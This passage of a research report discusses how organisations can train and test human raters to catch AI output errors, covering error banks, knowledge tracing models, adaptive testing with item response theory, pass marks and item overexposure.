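A language model then writes a summary of each region, based on 15 random examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The program finds the outside example that best fits this summary and the inside example that fits it worst, adds both to the lists, and has the model write a new summary. In one case, the first summary described highways at night in various weather. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model began to include in its summaries that the highways were clear of traffic. The outside examples keep the description from becoming too broad. Without them, the model described a group of pictures containing apples as "fruit".

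The method only partly recovered known regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41 on exam questions and less than 0.1 on two sets of images.

Stringham and colleagues compared IntegrAI with three other methods on seven combinations of model and dataset for which they already knew the failure patterns. They ran IntegrAI on the model's errors alone, without data on people. An AI judge rated how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed closely with a person's. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. It scored near 4, a strong match, in several cases, though its scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.47. IntegrAI scored 3.25 at best. The researchers judged that a description scoring 4 generally has enough detail to be useful, whereas one scoring 3 often omits something important and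 can mislead. Weak descriptions may be one reason why teaching people IntegrAI's patterns for a language model had not improved accuracy.

Clustering sometimes did at least as well as prompting. Mapper graphs, a method that groups neighbouring embeddings, scored 4.53 on maths questions but only 1.67 on health questions. These scores don't count the false patterns that a method proposes. Before teaching a pattern, someone should therefore measure its coverage and error ratio on outputs that weren't used to find it.

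### Why the bank needs sound look-alikes

A sound look-alike resembles an error on the surface but is correct, for example a genuine citation of an obscure journal or a correct calculation with a surprising result. The table already has 50 sound answers that cite a court case, and these would serve as look-alikes.

In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 radiologists in Vietnam a training set of 60 mammograms that concentrated on masses with spiky edges, a type that radiologists there often missed. After feedback, the radiologists read a second set. Their detection rate for these masses rose by 20.6% relative to the first set, but their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell by 18.5%. The second set was harder and there was no comparison group, so the training may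 not have caused either change. Trieu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they hadn't chosen the normal cases with false alarms in mind.

According to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, expert radiologists seem to notice departures from a mental picture of a normal image, rather than scan each image systematically. Building that picture takes many normal examples. Yet a breast radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that academic training doesn't usually cover how to read normal cases.

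The bank should also include sound items that don't look like errors. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* tested radiographers after a six-month course, on a set that deliberately included difficult non-cancer cases. They typically found 73.3% of the cancers and had a false-alarm rate of 49.5%. American radiologists had a false-alarm rate of 38.9% when they read the same films in ordinary practice. If every sound item in the bank were a difficult look-alike, overseers would seem far too suspicious and might learn to doubt their correct judgements.

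### How many items, and what wrong labels do

No published study appears to have established how many examples of an error type a rater needs to learn to catch it. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) offers a distant comparison. Pupils' average accuracy on a given pitch rose from 65.6% on the first attempt to 70.4% on the fifth and 72.7% on the thirtieth, with most of the gain in the first ten attempts. If raters learned to catch AI errors at a similar pace, about ten flawed examples per type would be a reasonable starting point.

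Each error type would need ten flawed and ten sound items for practice, the same number for a test before training, and the same again for a test afterward. That makes 60 items per type, or 600 for ten types. If two experts each spent 29 minutes on every item, as the clinicians did, the checking would take 580 hours. It could take less time, because planted errors need less checking and some sound items can serve several types. It would take more if the program had to offer each person items at several levels of difficulty.

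Cutting back on checking labels is risky. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) re-examined two widely used datasets that pair English sentences with formal logic, and found errors in 42.5% and 42% of the entries examined. Correcting them changed models' scores by up to 23 points. A learner who trained on such labels would receive false feedback more than 40% of the time.

Much lower error rates can still do harm. Suppose a bank includes 300 answers that old ratings marked as sound, but 18 of them (6%) contain a serious flaw. A rater who catches all 18 is marked wrong each time for raising a false alarm, while a careless rater who passes them is marked right. The adaptive program then makes things worse because it treats the careful rater as too suspicious of this kind of answer and schedules more practice in accepting it.

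Raters should therefore be able to dispute a verdict, and builders should recheck any item that their best raters keep getting "wrong". AI can help decide what to recheck first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* describes a method that directs people to the entries most likely to be wrong. With the best version of this method, an annotator reached 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. That accuracy is still too low for a training bank, so builders can use this kind of sorting to decide the order of review, but they still need to have the remaining entries checked.

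### Error types to set aside

Before anyone writes the practice material, the builders should choose a few error types to keep out of training. Later tests can use these held-out types to measure transfer, meaning how well raters catch kinds of errors they haven't practiced on. If the builders wait until training has begun, raters may already have seen examples of the types they choose. Choosing early also prevents the builders from picking, consciously or not, the types on which their course happens to do well.

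Whole types of error have to be held out of training. If invented citations are held out, they can't appear in the guidelines, in feedback on other items, or as a second flaw in an answer included for a different error. Two types with the same telltale feature, such as invented citations and invented quotations that both fail a quick search, should be either both trained on or both held out. The held-out material should also include natural errors. If one model generated every flaw in the bank, a rater could do well on an unfamiliar type just by recognising that model's style.

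## Tracking which errors each person can catch

Once a program has an error bank, it can start to estimate which error types each person can catch. A simple percentage of correct answers is a poor estimate because it is very imprecise with only ten or so items per error type, and a rater's early answers soon go out of date if the practice is working. Knowledge tracing starts from a reasonable first estimate, revises it after every answer and allows for learning. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from school and university students.

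### The Bayesian model

Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in the 1990s. For each skill, the model assumes that a person either has mastered it or has not. Nobody can see which, so the program keeps a probability of mastery. For an overseer, the natural choice is to treat each error type as one skill. As van de Sande (2013) explains in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, the model needs four numbers for each skill:

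- *initial mastery*, the probability that the person has the skill before practice begins;
- *learning*, the probability that someone without the skill acquires it at any one practice item;
- *slip*, the probability that someone with the skill still answers wrongly, for example through a lapse of attention;
- *guess*, the probability that someone without the skill answers correctly anyway.

The program updates the probability of mastery, m, in two steps. The first step weighs up the answer. After a correct answer:

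m′ = m × (1 − slip) ÷ [m × (1 − slip) + (1 − m) × guess]

After a wrong answer:

m′ = m × slip ÷ [m × slip + (1 − m) × (1 − guess)]

In each case, the top line is the probability that the person has the skill and gives this answer. The bottom line is the probability of this answer from anyone, with or without the skill. The second step allows for the chance that the person has just learned something from the item:

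new m = m′ + (1 − m′) × learning

Suppose a rater starts with a mastery of 0.30 for invented citations, with learning at 0.10, slip at 0.10 and guess at 0.25. If the first answer is correct, m′ is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.175), or 0.61, and the learning step raises it to about 0.65. If the first answer is wrong, m′ is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.525), or 0.05, and the learning step raises it to about 0.15.

The model assumes that practice works, so it applies the learning step even after wrong answers. With these numbers, van de Sande's formulas imply that the estimate never falls below about 0.12, even if the rater misses twenty invented citations in a row. A program should therefore also flag people who keep missing the same type of error, since they may need an explanation or a search tool more than another example.

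### Why raters should point to the flaw

A guess rate of 0.25 suits a question with four options, but many raters give only a verdict of "flawed" or "sound", and someone with no skill would get about half of those right by guessing. With a guess rate of 0.50, the same correct answer gives 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.35), or 0.44, and the final estimate is about 0.49 instead of 0.65.

Asking the rater to mark the flawed passage makes a lucky correct answer much less likely. If one sentence in a twenty-sentence answer is flawed, a random mark would hit it 5% of the time. The table shows how this changes the estimate. The last column uses 0.95, a common cutoff for deciding that a student has mastered a skill.

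| Response | Guess | Mastery after one correct answer | Mastery after one wrong answer | Correct answers in a row to pass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed or sound | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 6 |
| Choice of four passages | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Mark one of twenty sentences | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 2 |

People who guess would mark the right sentence more than 5% of the time, because some sentences look more suspicious than others. A program that records which sentence they mark could still reach the same confidence with far fewer items, which matters because verified items are expensive.

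High guess rates also bring the model closer to the point where guess and slip add up to more than 1 and a correct answer lowers the estimate. Researchers usually keep the sum well below 1. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page, Corbett and Anderson wanted guess below 0.3, and Baker, Corbett and Aleven later asked for both guess and slip to be below 0.5. A verdict that can be guessed by coin toss has a guess rate of 0.5, which is too high for either limit.

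Evidence from schools fits this reasoning. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, tested four models on 4,743 students practising maths online. They scored predictions by AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Bayesian model scored 0.77 when students filled in the answer and 0.65 on multiple-choice questions with one right option, and the other three models showed a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest guessing as one possible reason, though the two kinds of question may also have differed in other ways.

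Marking flaws doesn't help with sound outputs, because they have none. A rater who passes a genuine citation may or may not have checked it. The program could ask raters which citations they checked, or record which sources they opened.

### Where the four numbers come from

A program can begin with preset numbers. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) compared preset numbers with tuned ones on records of American school maths. Both versions ranked answers about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.67, but the preset version's probabilities were off by about 12 percentage points on average, versus about 3 after tuning. Preset numbers may therefore be good enough to show which error type a rater is weakest on, but not to decide that someone has passed 0.95.

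Tuning has to use each person's sequence of answers, because a group's average learning curve can't separate guessing from initial mastery. Suppose people who have the skill still answer wrong 5% of the time (a slip rate of 0.05). A group in which 36% start with the skill and the rest guess correctly 30% of the time will produce the same average curve as a group in which 56% start with the skill and the rest never guess correctly. Van de Sande shows that fitting to individual sequences containing both right and wrong answers removes the ambiguity.

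The baseline test can also give each person a separate starting value. Otherwise every rater, including the former librarian, starts at 0.30 for invented citations.

### Factor-analysis and neural models

Performance factors analysis drops the idea of a hidden state and predicts the next answer from counts of earlier ones. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, give the formula, which in words is:

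chance of a correct answer = σ(sum, over the skills the item needs, of easiness + a × past correct answers + b × past wrong answers)

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Each skill has its own easiness and its own values of a and b, which the program fits to past data. Suppose an error type has an easiness of −0.5, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.05. A new rater would have a 38% chance of answering correctly. After four correct answers and two wrong ones, the sum is −0.5 + (4 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.05) = 0.8, and the chance is 69%.

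Further terms are easy to add. The best version that Gervet and colleagues tested also includes the person's general ability, the difficulty of the question and the person's totals across all skills. It uses the logarithms of the counts, so the tenth correct answer matters less than the first.

Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network instead. After each answer, the network updates a long list of numbers that summarises the person's history, and uses it to predict their chance of success on every question. Nobody has to specify how skills are related. Given enough data, the network could learn that people who catch invented quotations also tend to catch invented citations, or that an error early in a session means something different from one at the end. But the numbers in the list have no plain meaning, so a manager can't easily explain to a rater why the program recommends more practice.

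The original paper on deep knowledge tracing reported a 25% improvement in AUROC over the Bayesian model. According to Gervet and colleagues, other researchers later found a much smaller gain, partly because one of the datasets contained duplicate rows. Recent comparisons still usually favour neural models, but by varying amounts. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on four public datasets. The table combines some of that paper's AUROC scores with those of Saputra and of Zhang and colleagues.

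| Comparison | Bayesian | Factor analysis | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, American school maths | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Meng and colleagues, Korean test preparation | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Meng and colleagues, Australian database course | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Meng and colleagues, Taiwanese school maths | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Saputra, American school maths | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
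| Zhang and colleagues, eighth attempt at a skill | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The neural model scores 0.01 to 0.06 higher than factor analysis. The Bayesian model's results are much less consistent. It scored 0.57 in Meng and colleagues' study and 0.67 in Saputra's, on versions of the same American data, so much of its apparent weakness may come from how researchers prepare the data and fit the model.

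Zhang and colleagues found that the neural models' advantage came mostly in a student's early attempts at a skill. On the first attempt, the neural models scored about 0.63, while the two older models scored about 0.49, no better than chance. By the eighth attempt, the gap was about 0.02. A neural network can use a student's record on other skills before it has any answers on the new one. A rater's baseline results would give the simpler models some of the same information.

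Some of the remaining advantage also comes from the data each model receives. Saputra gave a neural network and two logistic models, which are closely related to factor analysis, the same last 20 answers from each student. The network scored 0.699. The logistic model that used only counts scored 0.691, and the other, which also used the most recent answers and how long ago the skill last came up, scored 0.705. Saputra trained only one small network, so larger ones might do better, but an organisation would lose little by starting with the simpler approach.

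### How much data each model needs

Gervet and colleagues found that logistic models predicted best on four of nine datasets and deep knowledge tracing on five. Logistic models did better on moderate-sized datasets and on those with very many answers per student, while deep knowledge tracing did better on large datasets and where exact timing mattered most.

The most relevant dataset for raters may be one used in Pavlik and Eglington's *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing*. In it, 478 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filled in missing words in sentences about statistics. They gave 58,316 answers, about 122 each. Pavlik and Eglington used a program to search for the most useful terms to include in a logistic model. On this dataset and two others, the resulting models predicted better than deep knowledge tracing, typically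 with hundreds of times fewer parameters, or even fewer.

A company with 50 raters who each complete 200 practice items spread over ten error types would have 1,000 answers per type. That seems like enough to fit the Bayesian model, which has four numbers per type, or basic factor analysis, which has three. Saputra's network learned from 2,800 students, and a network trained on 50 raters would probably pick up many accidental patterns.

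Language models can also trace knowledge when people answer in their own words. Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, predicted whether students would answer a tutor's next question correctly. With about 1,600 training dialogues from real students, ordinary neural tracing models scored between 0.52 and 0.56, and a language model tuned for the task scored 0.65. The tuned model scored 0.77 with about 2,200 other dialogues, in which GPT-3.5 played the students. A tuned language model might likewise learn from a rater's written explanations of what is wrong with an answer. The case for language models is weaker when the records show only whether each answer was right or wrong. Abboud (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found that specialised tracing models predicted students' answers better than large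 language models, which were also orders of magnitude slower and more expensive.

### What counts as mastery

Changing the model also changes what a cutoff means. When Meng and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.80 to the American school data, 88.9% of the students' skill records reached it under the Bayesian model, but only 11.3% did under deep knowledge tracing. The Bayesian model estimates the probability that a student has the skill, while deep knowledge tracing estimates the probability that the next answer is right. If slip is 0.10, a person who has mastered the skill still has only a 90% chance of answering correctly, so requiring a 0.95 probability of a right answer would keep them practising indefinitely.

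A company should therefore choose its cutoff by checking how people perform on the items after they pass it. A very high cutoff is not a safe default either. In some cases Meng and colleagues examined, students with strong earlier records passed up to 3.26 times as often as those with weak ones. A similar gap among raters could keep the people who most need variety on a single error type for weeks.

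Predicting trainees' answers well also doesn't guarantee good training. *Predicting Students' Future Success* cites research showing that the models best at predicting a student's next answer aren't necessarily best at estimating how the student will do on a later test. For overseers, performance after training matters more, because they will work without the program's feedback.

### Tracing crowd workers

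The closest application to raters concerns crowd workers, who label data online. In *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to choose the best workers for a new task while also training them. They recruited 27 volunteers for one experiment and 35 for another. The volunteers first answered yes/no questions about three kinds of picture, such as elephants and planes. They then moved to a new kind, with questions such as whether a flower was a petunia. They completed three rounds of ten practice questions, saw the correct answers after each round, and then answered ten test questions.

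Sun and colleagues modelled each worker's learning with a curve:

chance of a correct answer = σ(α × ln(K + 1) − β)

K is the number of practice questions the worker has seen, α is how fast the worker learns, and β is the difficulty of the subject. The program combined this curve with the worker's record on earlier subjects. It dropped the lower half of the group after each round, then picked the best seven or nine people. A beginner whom a simple ranking by score might have dropped could stay in by improving quickly.

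The chosen workers were right 79.8% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 76.4% to 77.1% for workers chosen by three other methods. In the second, they were right 96.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% to 95.6%. So few people were chosen that these differences could be due to chance. Practice brought a far larger improvement. After ten practice questions, average accuracy across all workers rose from 55% to 79% in one experiment and from 65% to 85% in the other. Neither experiment had a comparison group that wasn't given the answers, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the task.

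Sun and colleagues also calculated when training is worthwhile, assuming that a practice question costs as much as a real one. At these rates of improvement, ten practice questions yield more correct labels overall if the worker then labels more than about 23 pictures in the first experiment, or 33 in the second. People who rate AI usually judge far more outputs than that, but their practice items cost more to verify, and subtle errors in text are probably harder to learn to spot than petunias. The method also tracked only one skill at a time, and it used the results to choose people, whereas a training program would use them to decide what each person should practise.

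### Tracing how people learn to see

Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) went further in *Visual Knowledge Tracing* by predicting the specific answer, right or wrong, that a learner would give for a particular image. They recruited 150 people for each of three tasks: telling apart five butterfly species, sorting retinal scans into two diseases and normal, and sorting artificial figures into three groups. Each person judged 30 images with feedback and then 15 without. The median scores on those 15 were 11 for butterflies, 13 for scans and 9 for figures.

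One part of their model turned each image into a short list of visual features. Another tracked how a learner seemed to be using those features, based on the images, correct labels and learner's answers so far. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the learners and tested it on different learners. The table gives the average precision of the model's predictions during practice, which measures how well they picked out the answers people gave. A perfect score is 1.

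| Task | Image only, same rule for everyone | Past answers only | Past answers and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Retinal scans | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Artificial figures | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Tracking individuals helped on the two tasks where people clearly learned, but not on the artificial figures, where they learned least. The image also added information, because two scans with the same disease aren't equally easy to recognise. For raters, a program could similarly use the text of each output as well as its error type. It might then detect that someone catches invented citations in medicine but misses them in law.

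About 100 learners were enough to train this model, far fewer than most neural tracers need, but the tasks had only three to five possible answers and lasted about ten minutes. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose the images at random and didn't use the model's predictions to teach anyone. They showed that a program can track this kind of learning, but didn't test whether people learn more when it does.

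### What goes wrong with AI errors

*Checking one output can take several skills.* To catch a misquoted court ruling, a rater has to become suspicious, look up the case and understand it. The basic Bayesian model doesn't show which of these steps failed. Factor analysis can handle such items because it adds up the contributions of all the skills involved, but it wrongly lets great knowledge of the law make up for never looking anything up. The simplest remedy is to use practice items that depend mainly on one skill and to record the rater's steps, such as whether they opened the source.

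*Error types overlap.* Raters may be able to catch an invented citation and an invented quotation with the same check. If the program tracks the two separately, it wastes practice on a skill the rater already has. Pavlik and Eglington used LASSO, a fitting method that penalises every extra term and can remove one of two redundant skills. Gervet and colleagues found that the experts' division into skills added little to the predictions on most of their datasets. Builders could therefore start with a few broad error types and split one only when the split improves predictions of people's answers.

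Sound outputs also test a person's ability to catch errors. Recognising that an odd-looking citation is genuine takes much the same knowledge as spotting a fake, so the program should update its estimate of a person's skill with citations after both. Each sound output that resembles an error should be tagged with that error type. Passing it then counts as a correct answer for that type, and flagging it counts as a wrong one.

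*A change in criterion can look like mastery.* Suppose a rater who has learned nothing starts to flag every citation. If only fake citations count, flagging six in a row raises the estimate of mastery from 0.30 to 0.97, even with the guess parameter at 0.50. If genuine citations also count and alternate with fakes, the rater gets every second item wrong, and the estimate stays below 0.50.

Even with look-alikes, a single guess rate treats cautious raters and those who flag too much alike. Signal detection theory suggests basing each person's guess rate on their false-alarm rate instead. People who can't tell fakes from genuine citations will flag both equally often, so their guess rate should roughly equal their false-alarm rate on a flawed item and 1 minus that rate on a sound one. If the two raters from the start, who wrongly flagged 10% and 60% of sound outputs, each start at 0.30 and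 catch one fake, Rater A's estimate rises to 0.81 and Rater B's only to 0.45. No study appears to have tested this adjustment on raters, and it requires each person to rate a reasonable number of sound items. The program should still calculate d′ and the criterion from time to time as a check.

*People forget.* In the original Bayesian model, people never lose a skill, which may do little harm in a single session but matters over months of work. Extended versions add a forgetting rate. If 5% of people who have mastered a skill lose it in each week without practice, the estimated probability that a rater still has it falls from 0.97 to 0.79 after four weeks, and the program tests that error type again. For factor analysis, *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance* (2015) gives more weight to recent answers and reports significantly better predictions than earlier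 logistic models. Weighting recent answers also helps when a rater's skill changes for other reasons, such as tiredness or a new model whose fake citations are more convincing. Choosing a forgetting rate for overseers would still require repeated tests of the same people on the same error types after weeks without practice, and nobody seems to have published such data.

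## Testing raters with items chosen to fit them

An organisation also has to decide whom to hire as an overseer, which course each recruit should start on, and who is ready to work unsupervised. These decisions require scores that are comparable between people, including applicants who have never used its training program. An adaptive test, which picks each item based on the answers so far, can produce such scores with fewer items than a fixed test. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that adaptive tests assume a person's ability stays constant during the test, whereas knowledge tracing assumes that people learn as they answer. The program therefore gives no feedback until the test is over.

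### The item response model

Most adaptive tests rest on item response theory, which puts people and items on the same scale. In its two-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The person's ability is θ (theta), and the item's difficulty is b. Testers usually set the scale so that the average ability in a pilot group is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An error that experts miss nearly as often as novices has low discrimination, so it is of little use for telling better raters from worse ones.

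Two more formulas give the precision of a test:

information from one item = a² × P × (1 − P)

standard error of θ = 1 ÷ √(total information)

The table applies them to a rater with an ability of 0 and items with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Item difficulty (b) | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Items needed for a standard error of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 16 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.34 | 27 |
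| 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 89 |

Very easy items are just as wasteful as very hard ones, because the tester can predict the answer in advance.

These figures assume that nobody gets an item right by luck. *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Duolingo launched new question types on its practice English test, gives a version of the formula that allows for guessing. If raters only answer "flawed" or "sound" and can guess right half the time, a well-matched item yields 0.19 units instead of 0.56, and the test needs 48 items instead of 16. If raters have to mark the flawed sentence among twenty, about 18 flawed items are enough.

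The closest existing test for overseers comes from Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz (2026), in *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*. They gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 workplace problems, each with evidence and an AI recommendation. The recommendation was wrong in half of the problems. Participants made a first decision, judged the advice and made a final decision. On average, their final decisions were right 47.5% of the time.

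The items' difficulty ranged from −1.69 to 1.48 and their discrimination from 0.89 to 2.50. When an item's difficulty matches the person's ability, the most discriminating item gives about eight times as much information as the least discriminating one. Eight of the problems formed a scale for detecting AI errors. Its standard error was lowest, at 0.54, for people somewhat above average. By the formula above, reducing this to 0.33 would take about 21 items of similar quality. The test was fixed, with everyone answering all 24 problems, but its results show that the model can describe this kind of skill.

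### From pilot group to pass mark

An adaptive test for overseers would work as follows.

1. *Calibrate the items.* A pilot group answers them, and a program estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination. The group should resemble the people who will take the test, since an error in a contract may be easy for lawyers and nearly invisible to everyone else.
2. *Choose a start.* Without other information, the program assumes average ability and begins with an item of medium difficulty. For someone who has taken the test before, it can start from the earlier result.
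3. *Select an item.* The program finds the item with the most information at the current estimate of ability.
4. *Update the estimate.* Suppose the program assumes at first that abilities follow a bell curve around 0, and the first item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. A correct answer raises the estimate to about 0.53, and a wrong one lowers it to −0.53. The next item is correspondingly harder or easier.
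5. *Stop.* The test ends when the standard error is small enough, when the result is clear, or when the person reaches a maximum number of items.

Calibration normally takes hundreds of answers per item, according to Sharpnack and colleagues. If 200 people each answered 60 items at the pace of Mizrak's participants, about 83 seconds per problem, they would need 277 hours in total. Sharpnack and colleagues reduced the number of answers they needed by training a program to predict an item's difficulty from its wording. Builders could try this with AI errors, predicting difficulty from features such as the error type, the subject and the length of the output.

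To certify people, the organisation also needs a pass mark, which it should set before anyone takes the test. It can use the model to base the mark on the share of errors it wants people to catch. With a discrimination of 1.5, a person has an 80% chance of catching an error when their ability is 0.92 above its difficulty. If typical serious errors have a difficulty of 0 and the organisation wants overseers to catch 80% of them, the pass mark is 0.92. The organisation would need a separate limit on false alarms.

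Raters could be passed or failed by the rule used in the NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains that the exam stops once there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard. If the exam reaches its maximum length without that certainty, the final estimate alone decides the result. In the example, a rater with an estimate of 1.7 and a standard error of 0.33 has a 95% range of about 1.05 to 2.35, entirely above the pass mark. A rater with an estimate of 1.3 has a range of 0.65 to 1.95, which includes the pass mark, and has to continue. If the estimate stayed at 1.3, a clear pass would take nearly 50 well-matched items. A company might do better to send such borderline raters for more training than to use up its item bank on them.

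### How much shorter the test gets

Adaptive tests of ability can be up to 50% shorter than conventional ones and just as reliable, according to *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016). It also cites a test of political knowledge that became more accurate with 40% fewer questions. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) shortened a chart-reading test from 53 questions to 27. In simulations, the standard error rose by less than 15% for most people.

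But a full-length test may contain many weak questions, and removing them can also shorten it. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025) describes a fixed 12-question version of the same chart test with similar reliability. Comparing adaptive tests with well-made short tests is therefore more informative. *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module* found that six or seven adaptive questions measured parenting knowledge as precisely as a fixed set of ten.

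Repeated testing can also save time. *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) simulated students taking nine five-question physics tests during a course, each using information from earlier ones. The 45 questions gave about the same accuracy as 60 questions split between tests before and after the course. This arrangement could suit a company that tests its overseers every few months.

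Adaptive testing shortens a test less for people at either end of the scale. *Establishing language and ethnic equivalence for health-related quality of life item banks* simulated three adaptive questionnaires, which needed an average of 8.5, 14.5 and 21.6 questions to reach a standard error of 0.3. People with very high or very low scores generally needed more. An error bank may have the same weakness, because it will probably have too few of the very subtle errors needed to tell excellent raters from good ones.

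A small organisation may not gain anything from adaptive testing. If each adaptive test saves 20 judgements, it would take 600 tests to save the 12,000 judgements used in the pilot. A company with 50 overseers would probably do better with a carefully chosen fixed test, unless its pilot answers also served as people's baseline results.

### Sound outputs and readiness to flag

An adaptive test needs sound outputs as well as flawed ones, or it will overrate people who flag too much, such as Rater B from the first example. If every item had a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, a test with only flawed outputs would put Rater A's ability at 0.56 and B's at 1.46. With equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, the estimates would be 0.92 for A and 0.41 for B.

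*Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes an established face-matching test that follows the same principle, with 20 pairs of photos of the same person and 20 of different people. An adaptive program that chooses freely might still pick mostly flawed outputs because they happen to be more informative. It could instead choose between flawed and sound at random, with equal odds, and then pick the most informative item of that kind. Strictly alternating the two would let raters predict the next verdict.

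Even a balanced test can mislead if it gives only one score. Riedl and Weidmann (*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, 2026) analysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, some of whom had received an AI's advice and explanations. Those who had this help differed in how much they deferred to the AI, at most nearly as much as they differed in judgement. Riedl and Weidmann point out that the accuracy of someone who defers to the AI should therefore change with the AI's error rate.

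Suppose one rater judges 90% of sound outputs and 40% of flawed ones correctly, and another judges 75% and 65% correctly. On a test in which half the outputs are flawed, the first rater scores 65% and the second 70%. At work, where one output in ten is flawed, the first is right 85% of the time and the second 74%, although the second catches more of the AI's errors. The program should therefore report separate scores for flawed and sound outputs, with a pass mark for each.

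### Problems with AI errors as test items

Uncertain verdicts do more harm in a short test. In a test of 16 well-matched items, one wrong verdict shifts the estimate of ability by about 0.17, half a standard error. In a test of 60 such items, the shift would be about 0.04. Test builders can use the model to help find the items to recheck, which are those that strong raters get wrong more often than weak ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses item response theory to look for wrong answer keys in tests of AI models. It also describes a version of the theory that allows for careless mistakes by able people, so that one such mistake doesn't count too heavily against an expert.

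The best items leak easily if they are used too often. If the program always picks the most informative item, every rater starts with the same one, and raters with similar abilities see much the same test. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that people can memorise and share such items and then score well without having the skill. This is a serious risk for a company with a small item bank, because raters often work in teams and talk to each other.

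Sharpnack and colleagues describe two common ways to keep items from being overused. A program can choose at random from the most informative items, or it can track how often each item appears and keep that rate near a target. Random choice lengthens the test only slightly. If every item were half a unit too hard or too easy, the 16-item test would need three more items. But random choice can't make up for a bank that is too small. With 60 items in the bank and 16 per test, an average item is seen by more than a quarter of raters, so items need to be replaced regularly. Raters may also consult another AI during a test. Mizrak and colleagues excluded 17 of their 900 original records for this reason.

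A single ability score can also be unfair. If one rater is better at checking citations and another at arithmetic, which of them scores higher may depend on the items the program chose. Mizrak and colleagues found that one scale fitted their data poorly and that three fitted better. The three scales measured detecting AI errors, combining evidence and controlling one's reliance on the AI, though these abilities were closely related, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.79. A company could require a minimum number of items from each broad error type and report separate scores when it has enough answers. Zhuang and colleagues also describe diagnostic models that estimate which skills a person has mastered. In one, called DINA, a person who lacks even one of the skills an item requires can only guess, so strength in one skill can't make up for the lack of another, as it can in factor analysis.

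An item's difficulty also changes as raters get used to a model. If they learn a chatbot's habits and an item's difficulty falls from 0 to −0.5, a program that still uses the old figure will overrate their ability. A new model can raise difficulty instead. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that many people look for outdated visual cues when judging whether a face is AI-generated, and that newer images fooled even people with exceptional face-recognition skills. Test builders should therefore include a few unscored new items in each test to calibrate those items, and use recent answers to recalibrate old ones. A certificate should name the models and error types it covers, and testing raters on held-out error types would show whether their skill extends further.

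### Selecting people or training them

Facial recognition offers some of the best evidence on selection. In many systems, software proposes a match and a person reviews it. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared such software with people's judgements of how similar faces look. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and their ability varied widely, as CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports. People who were better at recognising faces matched the software's judgements at least 15% more often, according to Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

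Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how good each reviewer is. However, the study measured agreement about similarity and didn't test whether reviewers caught false matches. A reviewer whose judgments of similarity are close to the software's might accept the same lookalikes as matches.

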